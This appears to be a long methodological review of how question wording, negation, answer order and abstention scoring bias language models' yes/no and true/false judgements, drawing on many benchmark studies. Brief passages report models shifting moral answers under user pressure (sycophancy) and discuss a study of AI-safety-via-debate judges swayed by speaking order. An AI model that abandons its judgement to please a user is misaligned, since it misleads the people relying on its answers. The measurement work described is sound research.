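The best models are different. Counting only plain questions would raise the floor from 0.57 to 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 0.675 to 0.98 for Gemma 4 31B. All nine models that passed did worst on negated questions about invalid inferences.

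The scoring of those questions is debatable, because an invalid inference may still have a true conclusion. If we know only that Savir might be at the party, we can't tell whether he probably will be. Yet the expected answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" is "yes". A careful reader might answer "no" both to this question and to "Is it probable that Savir will be at the party?", because the premise doesn't justify a "yes" to either.

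Gemma 4 31B's scores fit this explanation. It scored 100%, to the nearest point, on questions about whether a conclusion was "valid" or "invalid", where "yes, it's invalid" is clearly right. It scored between 85% and 88% on questions about whether the conclusion was true, correct or probable. A model that missed only the debatable ones would score about 87%, since 4 of the 15 question templates are invalid and half of their prompts are negated.

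Hasan and colleagues checked whether disputed logic caused the low floors. When they kept only the least controversial inferences, 10 of the 29 models passed. But that check left the expected answers to the negated questions unchanged. So there is good evidence that the small models are strongly pulled towards one word, but the floor understates the competence of the best models.

#### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

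The wording of a negation can affect accuracy more than its presence does. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", and "invalid" with "not valid", on the same inferences. Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with the separate "not".

| Model | Accuracy, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy, "not correct" or "not valid" | "Yes" answers, prefix | "Yes" answers, "not" |
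|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% | 17.1% |

They suggest that the ambiguity of "not" confuses the models, but confusion should push scores towards 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.5%, so it was consistently giving the opposite of the expected answer.

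In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" usually invites agreement, and "yes" means that he might be. If the answers were scored that way, Sonnet's accuracy would be 82.5%. The models that did worst may have understood the question as most people would.

"Does it not follow that...?" has the same problem. Average accuracy on it was 29.2%, compared with 49% to 58% for the other negated forms. Testers should avoid such wordings, including "Don't you agree that...?", because a "yes" to them is ambiguous. "Is it false that...?" is a safer way to reverse a question about a claim.

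### Which word do models favour?

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Daniel Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested five models for the same tendency, using questions drawn from legal documents in English, German and Polish. In the neutral form, the model chose between two named options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. The other forms asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", and one used "Don't you agree".

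In English, the models chose the second option more often when they had to answer "yes" or "no". GPT-4o chose the second option for 1,265 of the 3,394 questions in the neutral form, but answered "no" to 2,145 in the plain yes–no form. Across the five models, the increase ranged from 31% to 203%. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The results for "Do you disagree?" give little support to Braun's conclusion that the models favour "no" in English regardless of what it implies. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option when asked neutrally, but answering "no" to this question means choosing the first option. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times when asked neutrally, so consistent answers would have included 2,129 "no"s, but it gave only 1,476. The other four models also gave fewer "no" answers than their neutral choices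 implied.

A fairer check is to add up the "yes" answers to the two opposite questions. A model that never contradicts itself answers "yes" once per pair, or 3,394 times in all.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Total | Excess of "yes", share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 | +26% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 | +20% |
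| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 | +28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 | +30% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 | −2% |

By this measure, four of the models favour "yes" and GPT-4o is nearly neutral. In the English data, models endorse the first option less often when the question mentions it alone than when it offers both. The order of the options may be part of the reason, since questions that offered both generally named that option first.

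When the English questions changed from the neutral to the yes–no form, GPT-4o's correct rejections rose by 48% and its wrong rejections by 29%, so the change still affects the two classes differently.

#### The yes–no format and missing knowledge

Better evidence of a pull towards "no" comes from Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They put the same questions to four models in two formats. One asked for "yes" or "no". The other offered two written-out answers, so that a model could reject a statement without using the word "no". For each format they calculated accuracy on items where "no" was right minus accuracy on items where "yes" was right, which is the class gap with its sign reversed. Their negative bias score is

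½ × (difference in the yes–no format − difference in the multiple-choice format).

If a model does 20 points better on the "no" items in the yes–no format and 4 points better in multiple choice, its score is 8 points. Subtracting the multiple-choice figure removes any scepticism that appears in both formats.

Song and colleagues also sorted the questions by what each model knew. For the datasets of yes–no questions, they had the model choose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know" in three orders, and kept the question only if the choice stayed the same. The pull towards "no" was strongest on questions where the model had no relevant knowledge, with a positive score in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Models often seem to default to "no" when they can't answer.

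Giving the model relevant text reduced the bias, as did letting it answer that the question was unanswerable. Asking it to reason step by step usually increased the bias. In three of the four models, replacing a plain "yes" or "no" answer with a choice between "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" also generally reduced the bias, even though the options meant the same thing. A preference for the word itself is therefore a likely cause, although the model may also favor a particular letter or position.

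This matters for any test with obscure claims. Suppose a model knows nothing about a fifth of the claims in each class, answers "no" to those, and is right on the rest. When the question is "is it true?", its A_T is 80% and its A_F is 100%. Asking "is it false?" instead swaps the two figures, although the model's knowledge is the same.

#### Why a new model could lean either way

Hasan and colleagues found that 15 models lean towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". The direction can differ even between sizes of the same model. Qwen3's bias is +0.84 with 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 with 4 billion, +0.28 with 8 billion and −0.39 with 14 billion. The 4-billion-parameter version had a stricter output format than the others, which might have affected its answers.

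Whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no" also depends on the question. On the easiest inference, from "probably" to "might", 28 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes". On the hardest, they split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", so the same model can favour different words on easy and hard claims.

A model's preference for "yes" or "no" also depends on language and phrasing. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which compares models' judgements about stories in several languages, found that every combination of model and language favoured "no" when the questions were plain. The size of the preference depended mainly on the particular combination. When the questions were negative, the preference switched to "yes" in 19 of 48 combinations.

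Earlier turns in a conversation can also shift a model's preference for "yes" or "no". *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures this preference on moral questions by adding the share of "yes" answers to "is it wrong?" and the share to "is it acceptable?", then subtracting 1. After a user put pressure on the model, this figure moved clearly towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and type of pressure, and towards "yes" in 9. The largest shift was 26 points. A test with only one wording would record half of that, 13 points, as a change of moral opinion.

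A model's measured pull toward "yes" or "no" probably combines several effects, including a tendency to use one word, a default answer for unknown facts and a particular reading of the question. "Yes" also tends to come before "no" in the prompt, so a preference for the first option can be mistaken for a preference for the word. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the two. These effects vary with the model, the language and the difficulty of the claims, so a tester has to measure the pull for each new combination.

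### When a speaker states the claim

Attributing a claim to someone can change a model's verdict even when the question is still about whether the claim is true. *AfriSyCo* (2026) uses questions in African languages to compare follow-up messages that assert an answer with messages that only mention it. Models chose the answer 30.4 points more often when the message asserted it, averaged over three families of prompts.

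Telling the models to verify the answer made them choose it less often overall, but it widened the gap between how often they chose asserted answers and how often they chose merely mentioned ones, from 20.5 to 40.2 points. The size of the effect varied widely with the exact wording and the model.

#### Asking about the belief instead of the fact

Asking a model what the speaker believes is a different task from asking it whether a claim is true, although reports of the results can make both sound like tests of truth judgement. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, KaBLE, to test whether models can tell fact, belief and knowledge apart. In one of its tasks, a user says "I believe that X" and asks "Is it true that X?" In another, the user says the same thing but asks "Do I believe that X?"

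The version published in 2025 covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify...*, the most recent models were over 90% reliable at checking whether statements were true or false. They did much worse with sentences beginning "I believe that".

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the belief task with 10 openly available models and 18 verbs or verb phrases. They used 500 factual and 500 false statements. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "undeterminable", and the right answer was always "yes" because the user had just stated the belief.

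The models confirmed beliefs in factual statements more often than beliefs in false ones for most verbs, but the gap varied widely:

| Wording | Gap between factual and false claims, in points |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that..." | +50 |
| "I am certain that..." | +49 |
| "I believe that..." | +28 |
| "I seriously doubt that..." | −14 |

The reversal for "seriously doubt" makes sense if the models' answers depended on whether the claims were true. Doubting a false claim is correct, so the model answers "yes" when asked about doubting it.

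The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. One user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B took the question to be whether this was true, corrected the names of the pope and the religion, and answered "no". In a sample of 9,000 responses, 43% contained this kind of fact-checking. On false claims, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

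Nguyen and Salim then added a sentence telling the models to answer the question about the user's belief, not to check facts. For the four positive belief verbs ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"), accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. Requiring a fact-check instead lowered it to 37.2%. So the models could often do the task but had been answering whether the claim was true.

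These figures count how often the model says "yes, you believe that" when the claim is false, so none of them is an A_F. A model that replies "no, that's false" has judged the claim correctly but gets no credit. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, correctly rejected 83% of false claims when asked whether they were true, but confirmed the user's belief in only 59% of them.

Because "yes" is always the correct answer, a stronger tendency to answer "yes" would also raise the scores. Nguyen and Salim rotated the options, which rules out a preference for the first position but not for the word "yes". The instruction also raised accuracy on factual claims from 86.2% to 94.5%, which is consistent with a general tendency to answer "yes".

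Models can't just have become more willing to confirm every belief by the same amount, because that would have left the distance between the two classes unchanged on the z scale used for d′. The distance fell from 1.13 to 0.73, though these figures are rough because they come from averages over ten models. Adding questions whose correct answer is "no", such as "I believe that X. Do I doubt that X?", would settle the matter.

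### Sampling several wordings

If one question can't be trusted, the tester needs several. Five affirmative questions with nearly the same meaning won't help much if the model has a strong pull towards "yes", because the pull will affect all five answers. In the benchmark by Hasan and colleagues, average accuracy on the five plain forms differed by only four points, while accuracy on the five negated forms ranged from 29% to 58%. Changing the activity in the prompt from a party to a meeting or another event moved a model's accuracy by 3.4 points on average. It is therefore better to vary the polarity and form of the question first and spend less effort on incidental details.

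*Truth in Contrast* has a single pair of phrases and also a set of five matched pairs, such as "agrees with the facts" and "conflicts with the facts". Because each affirmative phrase has a counterpart, averaging the results for a pair tends to cancel a preference for one kind of phrase.

The cancellation fails near 0% and 100%, as *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* points out. Suppose a model accepts 90% of true claims under both polarities, so it says "yes" to 90% of the "is it true?" questions and 10% of the "is it false?" ones. A pull that removes 20 points of "yes" answers lowers the first figure to 70%, but the second can fall only 10 points, to 0%. The average A_T is then (70% + 100%) / 2, or 85%, which is five points lower than it would be without the pull.

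Polarity can also change how often a model gives any verdict. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?" about 5,000 fact-checked claims in 47 languages, putting each question in the language of the claim. The table shows how many claims received a definite verdict.

| Model | "Is this true?" | "Is this false?" | "Is this true or false?" |
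|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,494 | 1,852 | 1,526 |
| GPT-4o | 2,086 | 2,200 | 2,085 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2,116 | 2,486 | 3,068 |
| Mistral 7B | 2,269 | 1,997 | 3,328 |

GPT-4 gave 24% more definite verdicts when asked whether the claim was false, and Mistral 7B gave 12% fewer. Accuracy among definite verdicts therefore covers different claims under each wording, so a tester should also consider the full set of claims when comparing the wordings.

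Another approach is to give credit only when a model answers every wording of a question correctly. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) do this in *FramingQA*, a benchmark covering law, finance, medicine and robotics. To test whether a model recognises a legal problem as one about courts, they ask "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?", along with versions that name a wrong category or add a leading premise. Across nine openly available models, they found that a model could have high average accuracy and still answer every version correctly in almost no cases.

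Strict scoring exposes contradictions, but the score depends heavily on how many versions of each case are tested. Each case in the yes–no part of *FramingQA* has at least 54 versions. If a model were right on 95% of them and its errors were independent, it would get all 54 right only 6% of the time. Real errors cluster, so the figure would be higher, but a strict score still means little unless it is reported with the number of versions. Ambiguous tags such as "correct?" also make it harder to tell whether a model has contradicted itself or read the question differently.

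For most truth tests, a handful of clear wordings is enough. The tester chooses them before seeing the results, with "yes" meaning "true" in half of them and "false" in the other half, and converts each answer into a verdict on the claim before scoring. If asking every question about every claim is impractical, the tester can assign wordings at random, keeping the mix the same for true and false claims. A method and its baseline need the same set of wordings. Otherwise, one could look better just because its prompt happens to suit it.

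The write-up should give the mean and range of accuracy on true claims (A_T) and on false claims (A_F) across the question wordings. The range of overall accuracy is much less informative, because opposite changes in the two classes offset each other. For DeepSeek-R1 32B in the probability benchmark, going from plain to negated questions lowered accuracy on valid inferences by 87 points and raised it on invalid ones by 59, so the mean of the two fell by only 14 points.

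## The order of answers and arguments

If a tester always labels the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", a model that favours A will do well on true claims and badly on false ones. It will seem too ready to accept claims even if it has no bias towards "true".

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 true claims and 100 false ones. In each class, the model judges 60 claims correctly whichever option comes first, gets 20 wrong either way, and picks option A for the other 20, whether A means true or false. Its scores then depend on how the tester orders the options.

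| Arrangement | A_T | A_F | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(A) True" with every claim | 80% | 60% | +20 points |
| "(A) False" with every claim | 60% | 80% | −20 points |
| A random order for each claim | usually 66% to 74% | usually 66% to 74% | 0 on average |
| Both orders for each claim | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A random order removes the class gap on average but leaves noise. For the 20 true claims that depend on the order, whether A is the correct letter is random, so the number the model gets right varies like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Two shuffles of the same claims will typically give values of A_T that differ by two or three points, enough to make a useless method look slightly better than its baseline unless both use the same shuffle. Giving each order to exactly half of the true claims hardly helps, because which claims get which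 order is still random. The noise shrinks as the test grows, to a standard deviation of 0.7 points with 1,000 true claims.

Presenting every claim in both orders removes this noise but doubles the number of queries. It also shows that the verdict depends on the order for 20% of the claims, which a random order would hide, but it can't correct those verdicts. Each of these claims counts as half right, which brings the model's score to 70%. If the tester gave credit only for claims judged correctly in both orders, the score would be 60%, so the write-up should state which scoring rule the tester used.

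A swap also helps show what a model's answers depend on. Chodavarapu tested three image-reading models on 1,218 statements about where things are in a picture. About half of the statements were true. The table shows how often each model answered "true".

| Model | A means "true" | A means "false" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74% | 98.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 15% |
| Idefics2-8B | 62% | 57% |

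In the first arrangement, both LLaVA models seem to accept too many claims. The second shows that LLaVA-1.5 favored the word "true" and LLaVA-NeXT favored the letter A, or perhaps the first option, since A came first in both arrangements.

### Separating position, word and verdict

When a question ends with "answer yes or no", a model may favor "yes" because it prefers that word, the first option or affirmative answers. Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* separates these preferences with a crossed design, asking the question with every combination of word, position and meaning.

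The test used 20 moral dilemmas. In each, one course of action does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and the model must decide whether to endorse it.

#### The flip pair

The basic unit is a flip pair: two prompts that pose the same decision and differ in one feature. One asks "Do you approve" of the action and the other "Do you oppose" it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when endorsing takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when endorsing takes a "no". Then

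z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋.

The symmetric part, z, measures the model's opinion, and the antisymmetric part, b, measures its pull towards "yes". A pull towards "yes" raises p₊ and lowers p₋, so it cancels in their sum. A favourable opinion raises both, so it cancels in their difference.

If p₊ is 0.80 and p₋ is 0.30, then z is 0.10 and b is 0.50. The model barely leans towards approval or disapproval but is strongly biased towards answering "yes", so its answer to the first question alone would look like firm approval.

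These formulas also apply to a truth test with equal numbers of true and false claims, if p is the share of "true" verdicts. Then z equals the leaning towards "true", (G_t + G_f) / 2, and b equals the pull towards "yes", (G_t − G_f) / 2.

#### Splitting the contrast

Because "yes" usually comes first, b also includes any pull towards the first option. Huang therefore repeats each pair with "no" first. If d_yf is the value of b with "yes" first and d_nf its value with "no" first, then

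position term = ½ (d_yf − d_nf)

word term = ½ (d_yf + d_nf).

A preference for the first option favours "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, so it cancels in the sum. A preference for the word "yes" or "no" is the same in both orders, so it cancels in the difference. The two terms add up to d_yf, the contrast that an ordinary flip test measures.

#### Neutral labels

The word term still combines any bias toward the word "yes" with any bias toward affirming whatever the question asks. The third step separates them by replacing the words with letters and independently varying the question, the meaning of the letters and the order, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts.

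| Question | Options as listed | Answer that endorses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Approve? | A for yes, B for no | A, first, affirms |
| Approve? | B for no, A for yes | A, second, affirms |
| Approve? | B for yes, A for no | B, first, affirms |
| Approve? | A for no, B for yes | B, second, affirms |
| Oppose? | A for yes, B for no | B, second, denies |
| Oppose? | B for no, A for yes | B, first, denies |
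| Oppose? | B for yes, A for no | A, second, denies |
| Oppose? | A for no, B for yes | A, first, denies |

The preference for affirming, which Huang calls verdict attachment, is the average endorsement rate in the top four rows minus the average in the bottom four. Each letter and position appears equally often in both halves, so their effects cancel. In the same way, comparing the A rows with the B rows gives the letter preference, and comparing the "first" rows with the "second" rows gives the position preference.

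#### Two opposite results

Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differ in how much reasoning the tester requests. The precision of the results depends much less on the number of trials than on the number of dilemmas, which is at most 18 per comparison.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest ordinary contrast, −0.91. This is the sum of a word term of −0.70, which favours "no", and a position term of −0.21, which favours the second option. With "no" first, the contrast would have been only −0.49. The preference for affirming was +0.04, with an interval that includes zero.

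GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning would pass the ordinary test. Its contrast was −0.08 and its word term was −0.03, and both intervals include zero. But when it answered with neutral letters, its preference for affirming was +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), the largest of any configuration. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this preference in the yes–no format, or the model may behave differently when it answers with letters.

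Huang's software could read all four answers in only 736 of Sonnet's 1,728 sets, so the −0.70 rests on less than half the planned data. The Luna result depends on how the tester reverses the question. When Huang asked about the opposite course of action instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", Luna's preference for affirming fell to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, and a word term of −0.29 appeared. Sonnet's word term grew to −0.85 under the same change, so its tendency towards "no" is the more robust finding.

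Requesting more reasoning reduced some of these effects. Sonnet 4.5's contrast moved towards zero by 0.70, and Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest setting. But models don't always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

Moral dilemmas have no labels, so these results don't measure A_T or A_F, and applying them to factual claims is an inference. The bias was largest when a model was nearly undecided between the two courses of action and disappeared when it strongly favoured one. Similarly, the pull towards "no" on factual questions was strongest where models lacked the relevant knowledge.

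### The design applied to labelled claims

With labels, a tester can find out which class each bias helps or hurts.

| Change or comparison | Correct verdict | Bias it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the options ("false or true") | Stays the same | A preference for a position, or for the letter that goes with it |
| Keep the order but exchange the letters | Stays the same | A preference for a letter |
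| Reverse the question ("is it false?") | Stays the same | A pull towards "yes" or "no", or towards affirming |
| Negate the claim | Reverses | A leaning towards one verdict, if both versions get the same one, mixed with misread negations |
| Compare A_T with A_F | Not applicable | The total of all these leanings, with no indication of the cause |

The last comparison is most useful after the tester has averaged over the other versions. Any remaining gap then reflects a real bias towards one verdict or a difference in difficulty between the true and false claims.

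A tester who only wants fair values of A_T and A_F needs four versions of each question, with each polarity in both orders. Averaging over them cancels a bias toward "yes" or toward affirming, except where accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. The eight versions with neutral letters are for finding out which of the two biases the model has.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) uses two measures for pairs of statements. The first is the difference between how often a judge picks the factual answer when it comes first and when it comes second. The second is how often the judge makes the same choice after the labels change from A and B to 1 and 2. A judge that always picks the first option would score perfectly on the second measure, so a tester needs both.

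### How large the bias is on factual questions

The best recent measurements of how answer order affects accuracy come from multiple-choice exams. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. They moved the correct answer to A for every question, then to B, C and D. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions.

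| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

They conclude that larger models and step-by-step reasoning both reduce the bias. The evidence is better for reasoning than for size, because on direct answers the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 has a larger gap than the 32-billion one, and DeepSeek-V4 has a larger gap than DeepSeek-V3.2. A test that asks only for "true" or "false" resembles the direct-answer setting, so it is likely to show more bias than one that lets the model reason.

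The gap also depends on the language. Even with step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. Thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy nearly the same in every position.

In newer models, much of the apparent order effect may be random variation between runs. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on the same MMLU questions with the answer options in different orders, and also repeated one order. For gpt-6.1-sol, 1.6% of answers changed between two orders and 1.7% changed between two runs of the same order. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only gpt-6-luna's answers changed clearly more often after reordering, at 21.0% against 16.8%. A tester who swaps the options without also repeating the original order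 would attribute all of these changes to position.

#### Measurements that miss or exaggerate the bias

Comparing accuracy before and after shuffling the answer options can miss a position bias completely. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters in both orders, a model that favours A gains on some questions and loses on others, so its accuracy barely changes. Moving every correct answer to the same letter, as Li and colleagues did, is a much stronger test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that shuffling the options of a law-school admission test made no significant difference to any model's accuracy. Its better evidence against a position bias is that the models chose the letters about equally often.

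Position bias is also harder to detect when accuracy is high. When a true-or-false verdict changes with the order, one of the two answers is wrong, so the share of claims with order-dependent verdicts can't exceed 2 × (1 − accuracy), where accuracy is averaged over both orders. A model that is 95% accurate can therefore change its verdict on at most 10% of claims. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba on four models in which position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A test that uses only easy claims may therefore miss substantial bias on hard ones.

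The way a tester reads the answer can exaggerate the order bias. A common shortcut takes the verdict from the model's probabilities for its first token, without letting it write anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On 924 such pairs from all the judges they tested, the verdict taken from first-token probabilities changed with the order 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judges wrote out their answers.

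Accuracy moved by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. This is unsurprising, because always picking the first response scores 50% over both orders, the same as guessing. The shortcut is therefore a bigger problem when measuring bias than when measuring accuracy over both orders.

The answer key can be uneven as well. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that most models put the correct answer under A too often when they write multiple-choice mathematics questions. A model that tends to choose A would score well on such a test because of that tendency rather than its knowledge.

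### Corrections and their limits

Ok and colleagues compared two kinds of correction for position bias across 41 openly available models and 12 benchmarks. They first split the bias into two quantities. The flip rate is the share of questions where the model chooses a different option when the order changes, and the skew is how unevenly those changing answers are distributed across the option letters.

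In a true-or-false test, two models can have the same class gap even though the order of the answers affects more of one model's verdicts than the other's. In the example with 100 claims per class, 20% of verdicts depend on the order, and the model picks A in all of them. Another model might change its verdict on 40% of claims, picking A for three quarters of those and B for the rest. Both models choose A 60% of the time, and both have a class gap of 20 points when A always means "true".

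The first correction uses a small sample of questions to estimate how much the model favours each letter, then divides that preference out of the model's probabilities. PriDe, published in 2024, is the best-known version. The second presents each question with its options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities of each option, and picks the option with the largest product. The table gives averages for questions with at least three options.

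| Correction | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter | Pairs of models that change rank with the order | Change in accuracy | Change in consistently wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Both | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

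PriDe reduces the gap without making answers more stable. It stopped 3.5% of answers from changing with the order but made another 2.7% start changing. Combining an order with its reverse makes answers more stable, but the stable answer is often wrong. The share of questions that models got wrong in every order rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by 2.8 points.

With two options, the second correction works better against a letter preference. Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 0.80 when "true" is A, and 0.40 when it is B. Multiplying the probabilities from the two orders gives 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 for "true" and 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 for "false", so the verdict is "true". If the preference for A adds the same amount to the log-odds of A in both orders, it helps "true" in one order and "false" equally in the other, so it cancels exactly. A preference for the word "true" does not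 cancel, because the word goes with the same verdict in both orders.

Both methods need the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that changing the order is the only workable remedy when a hosted model returns text alone. It also notes that researchers still disagree about whether letters or positions cause most of the bias. A tester who varies both letters and positions doesn't have to settle that question.

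### The order of arguments

The order of two texts can affect how a judge model reads them as well as which option it picks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models chose the better of two summaries. Swapping the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of their choices, depending on the model. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes after reading both parties' arguments. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the outcome in 11% to 58% of trials. Neither study's figures measure how often the judges were right.

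*Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original machine-learning study and a copy with a planted flaw. Models often chose the original when the two were shown in one order but not the other. In these cases, their written reasons usually identified the flaw (92.0% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5). Giving credit only for choices that are right in both orders would count these cases as failures, even though the model found the flaw in one order and missed or discounted it in the other.

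#### When the correct side speaks first

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, recruited 369 people as judges through the online platform Prolific. Each read one debate, written by language models, about which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 judges who read debates without deliberate rhetorical tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%.

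The study is weaker evidence of an order effect than it appears from these numbers, because it used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The correct side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. Among judges who explained their decisions, accuracy was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29% on the four stories. The questionnaire and a judge's quoted comment indicate that the correct side spoke first in the two stories with the highest accuracy, but those stories may have been easier.

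Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but their calculation treats the judges as independent and ignores the small number of stories. The correct side came first in two of the four stories, and there are only six ways to choose those two. Even if order made no difference, the two easiest stories would both have the correct side first one time in six by chance.

Group discussions between models give another reason to expect order to have an effect. In *When Order Matters* (2026), several models discussed a question in turn and the majority decided the answer. When the strongest model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the group's final answers were more accurate. These models were taking part in the discussion, though, so the result doesn't show how a separate judge would respond.

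To measure the effect properly, a tester has to run every question in both speaking orders. If the statements were written independently, as in a single round of opening arguments, the tester can just swap the texts, as Carro and colleagues did. Rebuttals are harder, because swapping them would make the judge read replies before the arguments they answer. The tester then has to generate a new debate for each order, and any difference in accuracy will include the advantage of having the last word. The tester also has to swap the names of the sides separately, because if "Debater A" always speaks first, a judge's preference for the letter A will look like an advantage of speaking first.

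## Answers that decline to decide

A model sometimes answers neither "true" nor "false", however the tester arranges the options. It may answer "unsure", refuse to discuss the subject, or produce output that the scoring software can't read. These are all abstentions, and the rule for scoring them can change the model's measured accuracy on both true and false claims.

It isn't always obvious which responses are abstentions, because a model can express doubt and still answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) counts abstentions and attempted answers separately. When the researchers altered Qwen 3.5's internal activations to push it towards abstaining, it abstained in 88% of responses, but in 60% it also attempted an answer. Software also misses some abstentions in free text. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), GPT-4o found only 77% of those that human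 annotators had marked.

### Coverage and accuracy on answered claims

When a model is tested on true and false claims, coverage is the share of claims on which it gives a verdict, and accuracy on answered claims is the share of those verdicts that are right.

| | Right | Wrong | No verdict | Coverage | Accuracy on answered claims | Accuracy on all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 76 | 19 | 5 | 95% | 80% | 76% |
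| False claims | 48 | 12 | 40 | 60% | 80% | 48% |

Accuracy on all claims equals coverage, the share of claims the model answers, times accuracy on answered claims. The accuracy gap between true and false claims is zero if the tester excludes abstentions and +28 points if the tester counts them as errors.

When the model gives a verdict, it is equally reliable on true and false claims, with 80% accuracy on each. However, a user gets a correct verdict on only 48% of the false claims. The model accepted 12 of the false claims and gave no verdict on 40, so the 48% is easy to misread as meaning that it accepted 52. Computing d′ from 76% and 48% gives 0.66, while computing it from 80% and 80% gives 1.68. In the test by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o's low accuracy on false news claims also came mostly from missing verdicts.

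The overall coverage of 77.5% here hides the difference between 95% coverage on true claims and 60% on false ones. Dropping the abstentions also unbalances the test, since 95 of the 155 answered claims are true.

The 80% accuracy on the answered false claims also doesn't predict how the model would do on the other 40, which are probably harder. If the tester forced a verdict on every claim and the existing verdicts stayed the same, A_T would lie between 76% and 81%, but A_F could be anywhere from 48% to 88%.

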